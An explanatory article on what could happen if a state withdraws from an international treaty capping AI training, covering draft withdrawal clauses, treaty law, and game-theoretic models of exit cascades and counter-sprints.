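# Exit cascades and counter-sprints after one state leaves an AI treaty

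## What happens to an AI treaty when one state leaves

An AI treaty is an international agreement that caps or bans some AI development. None exists as of December 2026, but researchers have written drafts, and states have left other arms agreements. A common prediction is that if capable states signed an AI treaty and one of them later left, all the others would leave too and a race would begin. That prediction has several parts, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

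A treaty would most naturally limit training runs, in which developers fit a model to enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. The supply of these chips depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most important machines come only from the Dutch company ASML. A treaty could forbid runs above a set amount of computation and require inspections of big clusters of chips. It would probably also have to restrict some research, since better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. The draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025 combines all three measures, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

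States might want such limits for the same reason they want most arms control, which is that each accepts a restraint in exchange for the same restraint on its rivals. MIRI treats the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, as a coordination problem. No state gains from a machine that escapes human control, but AI brings real benefits and no state wants to fall behind. Some developers have begun to ask for limits too. Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI is calling for a ceiling on how powerful superintelligence can become, and that Anthropic wants safety measures to set the pace of work on the most advanced models.

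Checking that everyone complies is the harder part. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI systems often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's economic and military secrets to tell what it was building. Their paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned.

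Governments are still far from agreeing on a cap. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) found one line on the subject in China's official account. Neither government has announced a limit on what its developers may train. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, speaking at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

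### The options of a remaining party

Suppose, then, that a treaty does come into force and a state withdraws. Call that state the leaver, and the states still in the treaty the remaining parties. Each remaining party has at least seven options:

- hold, which means keeping to the limits after the leaver has gone;
- press the leaver to return, with offers or threats;
- enforce, through sanctions, a cut-off of chips or, at the extreme, sabotage or force against data centres;
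- renegotiate, perhaps towards a looser cap that the leaver would sign;
- leave without sprinting, where a sprint is an all-out effort to build more capable AI than the treaty allowed;
- leave and sprint;
- stay in and cheat, by training above the cap in secret.

A government can keep to the treaty's limits while pressuring the state that left, sanctioning it and renegotiating with it, and in the first weeks it probably would. A drawback of renegotiating is that if the state that left wins a looser cap, every other member sees that leaving can win concessions.

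A state that leaves without sprinting may only want the freedom to act later if it needs to, or it may lack the chips to do more. Its rivals will struggle to tell this kind of exit from the opening weeks of a sprint, since both begin with a legal notice and ambiguous activity at data centres.

A count of withdrawals misses states that stay in the treaty and cheat. A cheating state benefits from the other members' restraint and avoids the diplomatic consequences of leaving. If Vaynman and Volpe are right about how intrusive inspection would have to be, it also has a decent chance of getting away with it. The number of members therefore doesn't show how many states are racing, since a treaty could lose half its members without a race or keep nearly all of them and still have one.

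### Four links in the claim that all would race

The claim that "if one leaves, all race" usually carries a further thought, that the race would be both futile for the leaver and dangerous for everyone. Written out, it has four links:

1. The exit causes other exits.
2. Those exits become counter-sprints, meaning sprints that remaining parties begin in response to the leaver's exit.
3. The counter-sprints erase the leaver's lead.
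4. The race lowers safety margins.

If each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The 80% figure is invented, to illustrate that a chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. This is little comfort, because the bad outcome doesn't require every link. A state can cheat and start racing while still in the treaty, and two racers may be enough to make both careless, even if the state that left stays ahead throughout.

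An exit cascade is a series of withdrawals in which each exit helps cause the next. States can also leave close together because of a common shock, an outside event such as a war that drives out several states without any of them copying another. Both can produce the same sequence of exit dates. For example, in a treaty with five members, A might leave in January, B in March and C in April, while D and E stay. B may have left because it feared A's head start, and C because it could not face two racing rivals. Or a war may have broken out in December, and A, B and C may have separately decided that they needed better military AI.

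The two stories differ in what B would have done had A stayed. B would have stayed too if it left out of fear of A, but would have left anyway if the war drove it out. Persuading A to return in February could therefore save the treaty from a cascade, but not from exits caused by the war. When A weighs whether to leave, it should count against leaving only the exits that its own departure would cause. Real cases may well be mixtures, in which the war drives out A and B, and then C, which is far from the fighting, leaves because they did.

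A state that leaves the treaty does not necessarily join the race. A sprint takes chips, electricity, engineers and money, and the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else in AI, so most of the states that might follow a leaver out could do little to compete. A capable state may also decide that sanctions would slow the leaver more than a sprint would help it catch up. Whether exits lead to counter-sprints therefore depends more on which states leave than on how many.

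The third link is easy to misread, because a rival can match the leaver's sprint without erasing its lead. A lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level of AI. Suppose two states start level, the leaver begins its sprint on 1 January, and its rival begins on 1 May. If they then progress at the same speed, the lead stops growing but the rival stays four months behind. To catch up, the rival must go faster, through more chips, better methods or theft. At one and a half times the leaver's speed, it would catch up after eight months, at the end of the year. If AI systems do much of the research on their successors, even equal speed is an optimistic assumption for the rival, because the leaver has better AI to do that research.

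Much therefore depends on the response delay, the time between the start of the leaver's sprint and the start of a counter-sprint. The value of a four-month delay depends on what the leaver can do in that time. A state that expects to turn a short lead into a lasting military advantage will not be deterred by knowing that others will race too.

The last link concerns the safety margin, which is the time, testing and restraint that a developer devotes to avoiding catastrophe beyond what it would if speed were its only aim. Miles Brundage argues in the RAND collection that fierce rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible among commercial developers. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, worries more about a long period in which states don't know what their rivals have. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could give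 governments shared expectations and so make miscalculation less likely.

Kreps and Brundage disagree less than they seem to. Kreps is mainly concerned with misjudgement between governments, while Brundage is also concerned with accidents and misuse. A race could therefore reassure governments about each other's intentions and still leave every laboratory with less time for testing. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, which is hard to achieve just after an exit, when the state that left may have sent the treaty's inspectors home.

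The third and fourth links are also in some tension. A state with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to make time for testing. If its rivals close the gap, the state that left the treaty loses the advantage it sought, and all the states may lose the extra time that let them be cautious.

### Expectations before any exit

The prospect of exit cascades and counter-sprints can affect governments before any state leaves the treaty. A government deciding whether to leave will guess how the others would respond, and that guess can make it more or less likely to leave.

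Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working treaty is worth 10 to a state, and racing while everyone else keeps to the treaty is worth 12. The state leaves if it expects no response. But if it expects the others to start racing too, leaving first is worth only 6, so it stays. This is ordinary deterrence, and it works as long as the state trusts the treaty to last.

Now suppose the state doubts that the other members will stay. The treaty is worth 10 to it if everyone stays, but only 2 if another member starts to sprint while it is still inside. If *p* is the state's estimate of the chance that another member leaves first, staying is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 10 − 8*p*. Once *p* passes one half, this falls below 6, the value of leaving, so the state leaves even though the threat of matching had previously kept it in. It still prefers the treaty to any race that others would join, but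 it thinks a race is coming and doesn't want to start late.

A shorter response delay reduces both the gain from leaving first and the loss from starting second. Suppose every state can match an exit within weeks, so that leaving first is worth 5 and starting second is worth 4. Staying is then worth 10 − 6*p*, where *p* is the chance of another exit, and a state leaves only if it puts that chance above five in six. But to respond that quickly, a state needs chips, staff and plans ready, and to a nervous neighbour these look much like preparations to leave.

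Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology and expect from it, even if they are wrong, and that fear that a rival is close to a decisive capability could prompt a government to act first. Beliefs about treaties matter in the same way. A government convinced that one exit would start a general race has good reason not to leave first while the treaty seems stable, but good reason to leave quickly once it seems to be failing.

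American officials already speak of staying ahead as a form of protection. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments that think this way would still fear starting late under any treaty they signed.

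### Indirect evidence

No state has ever left an AI treaty, so all the evidence on the four links is indirect. Draft treaty texts and the general law of treaties can establish how much warning the remaining parties would get and what they could lawfully do with it, but not what a frightened government would choose.

Formal models, most of them from game theory, describe when exits spread or racers become careless. Their results follow from their assumptions, and somebody still has to check whether actual states resemble the players in the models. Past arms agreements show how governments acted when a great deal was at stake, but the cases are few and each has several possible explanations. They also involved weapons such as warships, which could not help design their successors as AI might.

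Statistical studies of treaty withdrawal cover many cases and can test whether one exit makes another more likely. But they do so by pooling arms control treaties with agreements on quite different subjects. Withdrawal records also don't show what a state built afterwards, so these studies mostly provide evidence about exit cascades rather than counter-sprints. Laboratory experiments and war games let researchers repeat the same decision while changing one condition, such as how much each player knows about the others, which they can't do with historical cases. However, the participants are not making real decisions for a country.

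Current data on AI are most relevant to the later links. Figures on chips and on the gaps between national industries indicate which states could mount a counter-sprint and how long they might take to catch up, and the behavior of today's developers gives some idea of how competition affects safety margins. But all of these data come from a world without a cap. After several years under a treaty, the gaps between states could be much narrower or much wider than they are now.

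## What draft AI treaties and treaty law provide for withdrawal

Governments put exit clauses in treaties partly because they make signing easier. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, likens such a clause to an insurance policy. A government that knows it can leave if cooperation disappoints will accept deeper commitments at the start. The drawback is that a state can benefit from the others' restraint for years and then leave when it suits it best. Drafters can make leaving harder, but then some states won't join, and some that do will cheat instead of leaving openly.

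### Withdrawal under the MIRI draft

The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have no end date and would make leaving very hard. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the paper's estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council.

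Article XV lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same wording. This wording rules out very few withdrawals, because arms control treaties generally let the departing state judge for itself whether such events have occurred (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*).

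The state must then give 12 months' notice. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. During the 12 months, the state must help the other members certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must give up or permanently disable every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices. It must do the same with its advanced chipmaking equipment. Treaty officials and Council members supervise the whole process. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements go beyond what they found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

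A state that fully complied with Article XV would therefore have almost no capacity to sprint when it left, and would have to violate the article to sprint soon afterward.

Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence may take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions", whether that state is a member, a former member or never joined. Except in emergencies, the acting member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then use cyber sabotage, seize chips or launch military strikes on AI hardware. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews the action, but the article does not require its approval beforehand.

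The legal basis for Protective Actions is weaker than the text suggests. Article XII invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and extends it to pre-emptive action, but Article 51 refers to an armed attack that has occurred. Members also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation or to retaliate, but a state that has left is no longer bound by that promise.

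Scher and colleagues want such barriers because, they write, if one country withdraws and races to superintelligence, "then others might follow". According to a later MIRI post, states that learn of a forbidden project will probably try to sabotage it. But if they have their own chips and aren't certain they can stop the project, they may abandon the limits and race too. On this account, whether an exit spreads depends heavily on how much the remaining parties trust enforcement.

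### A power determined to leave

One objection is that a state that wants to race will ignore Article XV rather than spend its last year in the treaty dismantling its own data centres. The two states most able to ignore it are also the two that the whole agreement depends on.

Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and kept working on nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and that the consequences "did not prove sufficient" to stop it. But they argue that clear terms strengthen deterrence, because under their wording every member would know in advance that a state that leaves gives up its right to AI infrastructure and risks attack if it sprints. They add that members who want stronger barriers could build in ways to shut off one another's chips.

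The reply works better for small states than for large ones. As precedents for Article XII, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Iran and Iraq were both much weaker than the states that attacked them, and neither had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which did acquire nuclear weapons, faced sanctions instead. A threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China would be far less credible.

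The draft would also let members keep their chips to run existing AI. This would create a compute overhang, meaning computing power that the treaty keeps out of frontier training but that a state could quickly redirect to it. Scher and colleagues accept that other members would therefore get less warning. They estimate that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if members instead scrapped existing chips and the industry that makes them. They decided that the benefits of today's AI were worth the extra risk, and they rely on inspection to catch a sprint early.

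Article X lets the Council order a surprise inspection, with access within 24 hours, but only by consensus. That is a weakness because the United States or China could give notice of withdrawal, begin training in secret, and use its remaining months on the Council to veto an inspection of its own sites. The earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have let a majority of a 15-member council approve the inspection. But the newer text gives the United States and China independent verification programmes, so the other country would still have its own intelligence.

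### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months. Finke assumes a cap on training computation signed by China and the NATO states, and worries mainly about a country outside the treaty. A country that has been far behind might get enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre for them. The signatories would need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, but the quickest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four. With four months' notice, a member that gives notice when construction starts would be free of the cap by the time the outsider is ready.

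Finke notes that the figure would change if builders got faster, or if the signatories could reliably prevent or foresee the outsider's build-up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Four months' notice is short compared with other treaties, but not extreme. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed the notice periods in 86 agreements, and four months falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly a quarter were shorter. The comparison is of limited use for arms control specifically. The paper drew a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, and Helfer points out that a large majority were bilateral. About 60% had some kind of exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Helfer reports that treaties requiring notice most often set the period at 12 or six months.

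*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the usual case for a long notice period, which is that it discourages sudden opportunism. The paper adds that an exit clause reassures each member that it can leave if others do. In Finke's case the threat is an outsider, and the treaty's own members need to get out quickly. When the threat is a member that wants to sprint, the same short notice period helps the leaver, because it already has data centres and the others have only four months to persuade it to stay.

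A longer period is not simply better for the remaining parties, however. Suppose state A gives notice on 1 January. It will be free of the limits on 1 May under Finke's rule, or on 1 January of the next year under a 12-month rule. State B would like A to stay, but doesn't want to start late if A goes:

| What B does | B's delay behind A, four-month rule | B's delay behind A, 12-month rule |
|---|---|---|
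| Gives notice two months after A | 2 months | 2 months |
| Waits until A has actually left, then gives notice | 4 months | 12 months |

The longer notice rule gives B more time for diplomacy, but if B waits to give its own notice, it starts much later. Its safest course is to give notice early and revoke it if A returns, which the law allows at any time before a withdrawal takes effect. Several governments could therefore give notice even though they would all prefer to stay, and each notice would alarm the others.

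One remedy is a clause that lets any remaining party leave on the same day as the first leaver, if it gives notice before that day. B could then negotiate until the last moment without falling behind. Neither the MIRI draft nor Finke's proposal includes such a clause. The MIRI draft instead discourages precautionary notices by requiring a state that gives notice to start dismantling its chips. But that leaves B with no lawful way to match A's sprint by withdrawing.

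Notice would probably cause some of the counter-sprint to start early in any case. The treaty binds all parties, including the leaver, until the notice period ends, so none may train above the cap, but the cap doesn't stop them from securing electricity, constructing buildings or recruiting engineers. By the time the withdrawal takes effect, the leaver's rivals could have shortened their response delay considerably, and the leaver could have used the same months to prepare.

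Notice periods have sometimes left time for an election or a change of policy before a withdrawal took effect. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement barred withdrawal for the first three years and then required a year's notice (Huikuri 2023). The exit took effect just after the 2020 election, and the next president soon rejoined. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993 and reversed it before the period expired. Neither case is a good test of a counter-sprint. Leaving the Paris Agreement gave the United States no lead that others had to match, and North Korea was not racing a rival that had to wait for its own notice period to end.

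### What the law allows the remaining parties

The general rules for withdrawal come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Article 54 permits a state to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. When one state leaves a treaty with many members, the treaty normally stays in force for the others, though Helfer notes exceptions, such as treaties that end when membership falls below a set number. A treaty between two states ends when either leaves. Drafters of an AI treaty could provide that it ends if the United States or China leaves, but Article XV of the MIRI draft has no such provision.

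A state's lawful withdrawal gives the other parties no right to stop complying. They may exclude it from the benefits of membership, but Helfer stresses that they can't respond by violating the treaty, because there has been no breach. A remaining party that wants to race has to give notice of its own withdrawal. It could cite the first exit as the "extraordinary event" that threatens its supreme interests, and no one could easily overrule that judgement.

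A breach gives them more freedom. Under Article 60, a breach is "material" if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run far above the cap would surely qualify. The other parties could then do any of the following:

- by unanimous agreement, suspend or end the treaty, either towards the offender alone or among all of them;
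- if the breach specially affects one of them, that state may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender;
- if one party's breach radically changes the position of every party, any of the others may suspend the treaty for itself.

Lawyers commonly give disarmament treaties as the example of the last situation, and a cap on AI training looks similar. B could therefore respond to A's secret run by suspending its own limits, even if C and D preferred to keep theirs. B would still be a member and could resume its obligations later. It would first have to notify the others and normally wait at least three months for objections. The Convention makes an exception for cases of special urgency, which a government facing a sprint would almost certainly claim.

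Helfer explains that these rules are deliberately restrictive, to prevent cycles of breach and counter-breach that would quickly unravel cooperation. But they also give an advantage to a state that waits out its notice period. If A gives notice, obeys the limits for the whole period and then starts training, B never gains the right to suspend, but if A starts a month early, B may be able to respond almost at once.

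The dismantling rule in the MIRI draft removes much of that advantage, because a state that kept its chips would be in breach before it left. Helfer adds that an exit that ignores a treaty's conditions has no legal effect, so the state remains a member and may be violating its obligations. Article XV doesn't make clear whether dismantling is a condition of exit or just a duty during the notice period. A government trying to justify a counter-sprint would have reason to argue for either reading.

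Article 62, on changed circumstances, would help the remaining parties much less. A state can use it to leave only if:

- the change was fundamental and the parties did not foresee it;
- the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

A remaining party could plausibly say that it signed only because its rivals did. But it would struggle to call an exit unforeseen when the treaty provides for withdrawal. Its obligation to stay under the cap would also be unchanged, even if complying had become more dangerous. Finke considers the article more likely to apply if a state that never signed gains a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

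Leaving out the exit clause, as Finke would do if there were no such outsider, would not rule out withdrawal entirely. Under Article 56, a treaty silent on withdrawal is presumed not to allow it, unless the parties intended otherwise or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, a state must give 12 months' notice. Some states under enough pressure have left regardless of the rules. Helfer cites Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies, which left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. They returned within a few years, and the organisations treated the exits as temporary absences. An absence of that length would matter far more in an AI treaty, because a state could train several generations of models in that time.

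### Raising the limits in steps

A treaty can also relax its limits gradually, so that a member under pressure can ask for looser limits instead of leaving. Finke proposes raising the cap in steps, each allowed once the parties have met agreed conditions. A new organisation would spend the first five years working out those conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

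Finke ties the increases to progress in managing the risks, but a similar mechanism could apply when a state leaves. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ operations and a state that leaves trains a model with 10²⁵. The treaty could let the remaining parties use up to 10²⁵ as well, while they continued to report their runs and inspect one another. The precedent is the "escalator clause" in the naval treaties of the 1930s. B could respond quickly and lawfully to A's sprint, and C would have less reason to fear B than if B had left the treaty too.

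The MIRI draft has no automatic step of this kind. Its Council could loosen the limits, but only by consensus, so if the United States or China were withdrawing, it could block the change during its notice period. After it left, the other country could loosen the limits alone, unless the Council had admitted more members by then.

To match a leaver in steps, the remaining parties must also know how far it has gone. Inspectors may have lost access to it when it left, and the remaining parties would be tempted to assume the worst and raise the cap too far. Even an accurate figure for its computation could understate its progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If the leaver resumed research at that pace while the others kept their research ban, after two years it would need only about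 a ninth of their computation to get the same result. The remaining parties would still fall behind if they matched only the amount of computation in its training runs, so a workable escalator would have to relax the limits on research too.

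## Models of whether the other parties leave too

Treaty law determines what the remaining parties may do after an exit. Researchers mostly use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out how those parties would choose to respond. Much of the relevant theory was developed for pollution treaties. It is useful here because theorists disagree about what the other members do when one leaves.

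### Dissolving or staying together

Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, studied which coalitions, or groups of players who act jointly, hold together when every player names the group it wants to join. They considered two rules for turning those choices into groups. Under what can be called the dissolve rule, a group forms only if all its proposed members name exactly that group, so one dissenter leaves all the others on their own. Under the stay-together rule, players who name the same group end up together even if another proposed member dissents.

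*Stable Coalition Structures* (Abe 2019) gives an example with three players. Players 1 and 2 both name the group of all three, but player 3 names a group of only players 2 and 3. All three end up alone under the dissolve rule, while players 1 and 2 form a pair under the stay-together rule. In a treaty, one exit ends cooperation among all members under the dissolve rule, while the other members carry on as a smaller club under the stay-together rule.

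Both rules are assumptions, not findings about how states behave. A theorist has to choose one of them, or something in between, before calculating whether a state would gain by leaving, because the gain depends on what the other parties do next.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO (the United Nations food and agriculture agency), uses the stay-together rule. He imagines ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's net benefit is

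wQ − cq²/2

where *Q* is the total cut in pollution, *q* is the country's own cut, *w* is what each unit of the total is worth to it, and *c* sets how fast its costs rise. Countries in the treaty choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, and each outsider considers only itself. With *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25, an outsider cuts 40 units. A member cuts 40 units for every country in the treaty, so each of the ten cuts 400 if all of them join. The last column below follows from Barrett's payoffs:

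| Countries in the treaty | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member's gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 12,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 9,600 |
| 7 | 11,000 | 20,600 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 0 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | −200 |

A country that leaves the full ten-country treaty gets 32,600 instead of 20,000, because it saves most of the cost of cutting pollution and still benefits from the other nine countries' cuts. Members have the same incentive to leave a treaty of any size from nine down to four, so only a treaty of three or fewer is stable.

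After the first exit, each of the remaining nine lowers its cut from 400 to 360, because its efforts now benefit one fewer partner. The leaver loses 3,600 as a result, which is far too little to keep it in. This punishment is small because the nine are only doing what suits them once the tenth has gone, but Barrett stresses that this also makes it credible.

The number three depends on assumptions about costs and benefits. With other assumptions, the same report finds stable treaties with anywhere from no members to all of them. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while as many as 200 can sustain it on others.

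Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, use the dissolve rule instead. They assume that when one or more countries leave, the rest stop cooperating and each does what is best for itself. Applying this rule to Barrett's ten countries, with the same costs and benefits, reverses the result. Each country gets 20,000 under the treaty of ten but only 3,800 with no treaty, so none leaves and the treaty is stable.

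Fear of a general race can therefore deter a first exit only if the other parties would leave too, as under the dissolve rule. If they would stay together, the treaty can more easily survive losing a member, but leaving is also more tempting.

### When a threat to dissolve is credible

Barrett objects that a threat to dissolve is not credible. In his example, once one of the ten countries has left, the other nine get 16,600 each if they stay together and 3,800 each if they split up, so they would lose more than three quarters of their payoff by carrying out the threat.

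Chander and Tulkens reply that tolerating an exit is rational only if the leaver is unimportant. If it had a lot of pollution to cut, or would have paid a large share of the costs, the other members would lose so much from its exit that they do better to keep it in by threatening to break up. This gives them a good reason to make the threat, but it doesn't explain why they would carry it out if the state left anyway.

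*The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) gives an example with three countries. If all three cooperate, each gets 1/3. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver gets 3/8 and the others get 1/8 each. If all three separate, each gets nothing. A short-sighted pair would stay together, since 1/8 is better than nothing. But the pair may expect a complete breakdown to be so bad that all three would return to full cooperation in the next round. By splitting up, they would each give up 1/8 now and get 1/3 in the next round. If they value a payoff in the next round at β times the same payoff today, splitting up is better when β/3 is more than 1/8, or β is above 3/8. Most governments are probably at least that patient if a round lasts a year or so.

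The weak point in this argument is the expectation that everyone would come back. Chander acknowledges that the repeated game has other possible outcomes, but argues that governments would settle on full cooperation because each can see that it is best for all of them. That is much harder to believe for an AI treaty. Countries can return to a pollution treaty after a bad year in roughly the position they started from. After a year of sprinting on AI, states would have new models and better algorithms, and some would have pulled ahead, so the leading state might not want to return.

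But a threat to leave an AI treaty may be credible without Chander's argument. Nine countries that abandon a pollution treaty to punish the tenth hurt themselves, whereas a state that answers a sprint with its own may be protecting itself. If it would rather race than hold back once another state has left, its threat to leave is credible even if it has no hope that the parties will reunite later.

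In Barrett's table, a member's gain from leaving a pollution treaty shrinks as others leave, from 12,600 with ten members to nothing with three. Several countries might well leave one after another, but each exit makes the next less attractive, which is the opposite of an exit cascade. Under an AI treaty, each exit would probably make the next more attractive, since every additional sprint makes it more dangerous to hold back. Pollution models therefore show how much depends on the other parties' reaction, but they are a poor guide to what that reaction would be under an AI treaty.

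The remaining parties could also punish a leaver by staying together. Chander notes that the dissolve rule represents the leaver's worst case only where a coalition benefits outsiders, as it does when members cut pollution that everyone breathes. Where a coalition harms outsiders, the leaver does worst if the others stay united. An AI treaty could do either. The leaver benefits if the remaining parties keep to the cap without retaliating, but if they act together to cut off its chips, it might prefer that they split up.

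The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gases, is a partial test. The United States, a major polluter, withdrew in spring 2001 (Finus 2004, *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*). Chander asked whether the remaining parties would implement the agreement or abandon it. They implemented it, and it came into force in February 2005 without the United States. That counts against the view that a treaty collapses when an important member leaves. However, staying required little of the remaining parties, because Finus reports that the Kyoto targets were close to what countries would have done anyway. The American exit also did not make it dangerous for Europe to burn less coal.

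A clause ending the treaty when a named state leaves would make the dissolve rule automatic, so nobody would have to carry out a threat that also hurt themselves. The other members would be free to sprint but not required to, and those that wanted to stay in a treaty together would have to negotiate a new one during a crisis.

### Thresholds and partial cascades

The two coalition rules allow only a complete collapse or none. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that also allows any outcome in between. His main example was a riot. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in.

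The same idea applies to a treaty with five members. Suppose A leaves whatever the others do, B leaves after one exit, C after two, D after three and E after four. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A's exit brings out B, the two exits bring out C, and so on until nobody is left. If B's threshold were 2 instead of 1 and the others were unchanged, A would still leave, but B and C would both wait for a second exit that never comes, and the treaty would keep four of its five members.

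The average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2. An analyst who knew roughly how committed the members were could not have predicted which outcome would occur. Only one government's threshold differed between the two cases, but an observer could easily conclude afterwards that the surviving treaty had much more loyal members.

Diplomats could save the whole treaty by persuading B to stay, while persuading E would keep only E in. But they would need to know the thresholds, and governments have reasons to misstate them. B may exaggerate how quickly it would follow A out, to deter A from leaving. Thresholds can also change, and a shock to every party, such as a war, might lower all five to zero.

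Counting exits equally is wrong for AI, because a few states have most of the chips. One fix is to weight each exit. Suppose an exit by the United States or China counts as three, any other exit counts as one, and the thresholds remain 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If A is a minor power, the count stops at one and the others stay. If A is the United States or China, the count rises to three, so B, C and D leave, and then E follows. The thresholds are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends only on which state leaves first.

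The weights would presumably also differ between observers, since governments worry more about a rival's sprint than an ally's. States also look ahead, which people in a crowd often don't do. B might have a threshold of two but leave after one exit because it expects C to leave next week. The larger gap is that the model takes thresholds as given. Nobody has measured them for an AI treaty, and explaining them requires asking what a state gains or loses by following others out.

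### Aarne and Petrie's two-state model

Finus lists three conditions for a stable treaty: every member does better than it would with no treaty, no member gains by leaving, and no member gains by cheating while it stays in. Most coalition models focus on leaving, but Aarne and Petrie (2025) focus on cheating in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove what a chip had been used for or refuse to run forbidden work. In an appendix, they examine whether a treaty that relied on such chips would last.

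Their model has two major powers or blocs. One of them can defect by secretly breaking the rules. As soon as the other finds out, it abandons the limits as well and the race resumes. This is the dissolve rule in its simplest form, since a treaty with two members cannot survive the loss of one. Three quantities decide whether defection pays:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, on a scale where the treaty is worth 1.
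- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or AI that escapes human control.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the state that defects first goes on to win.

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. The defector gets something only if there is no catastrophe and it wins, so staying in is better as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

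Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). With these values, (1 − P(doom)) × U(W) is 1.35, so the treaty is stable if P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. A state would have to think it had about a three-in-four chance of winning before it defected. If the other side detected the violation quickly, the defector's chance of winning would be closer to one half, and defecting would be worth only about 0.68.

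The estimated risk of catastrophe rests partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because they are estimating the risk in a world without coordination and include disasters short of extinction. They have less evidence for the value of winning. They estimate that a state that wanted territory and resources in proportion to their size might value victory at between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would value it at close to 1. They chose 1.5 as a compromise.

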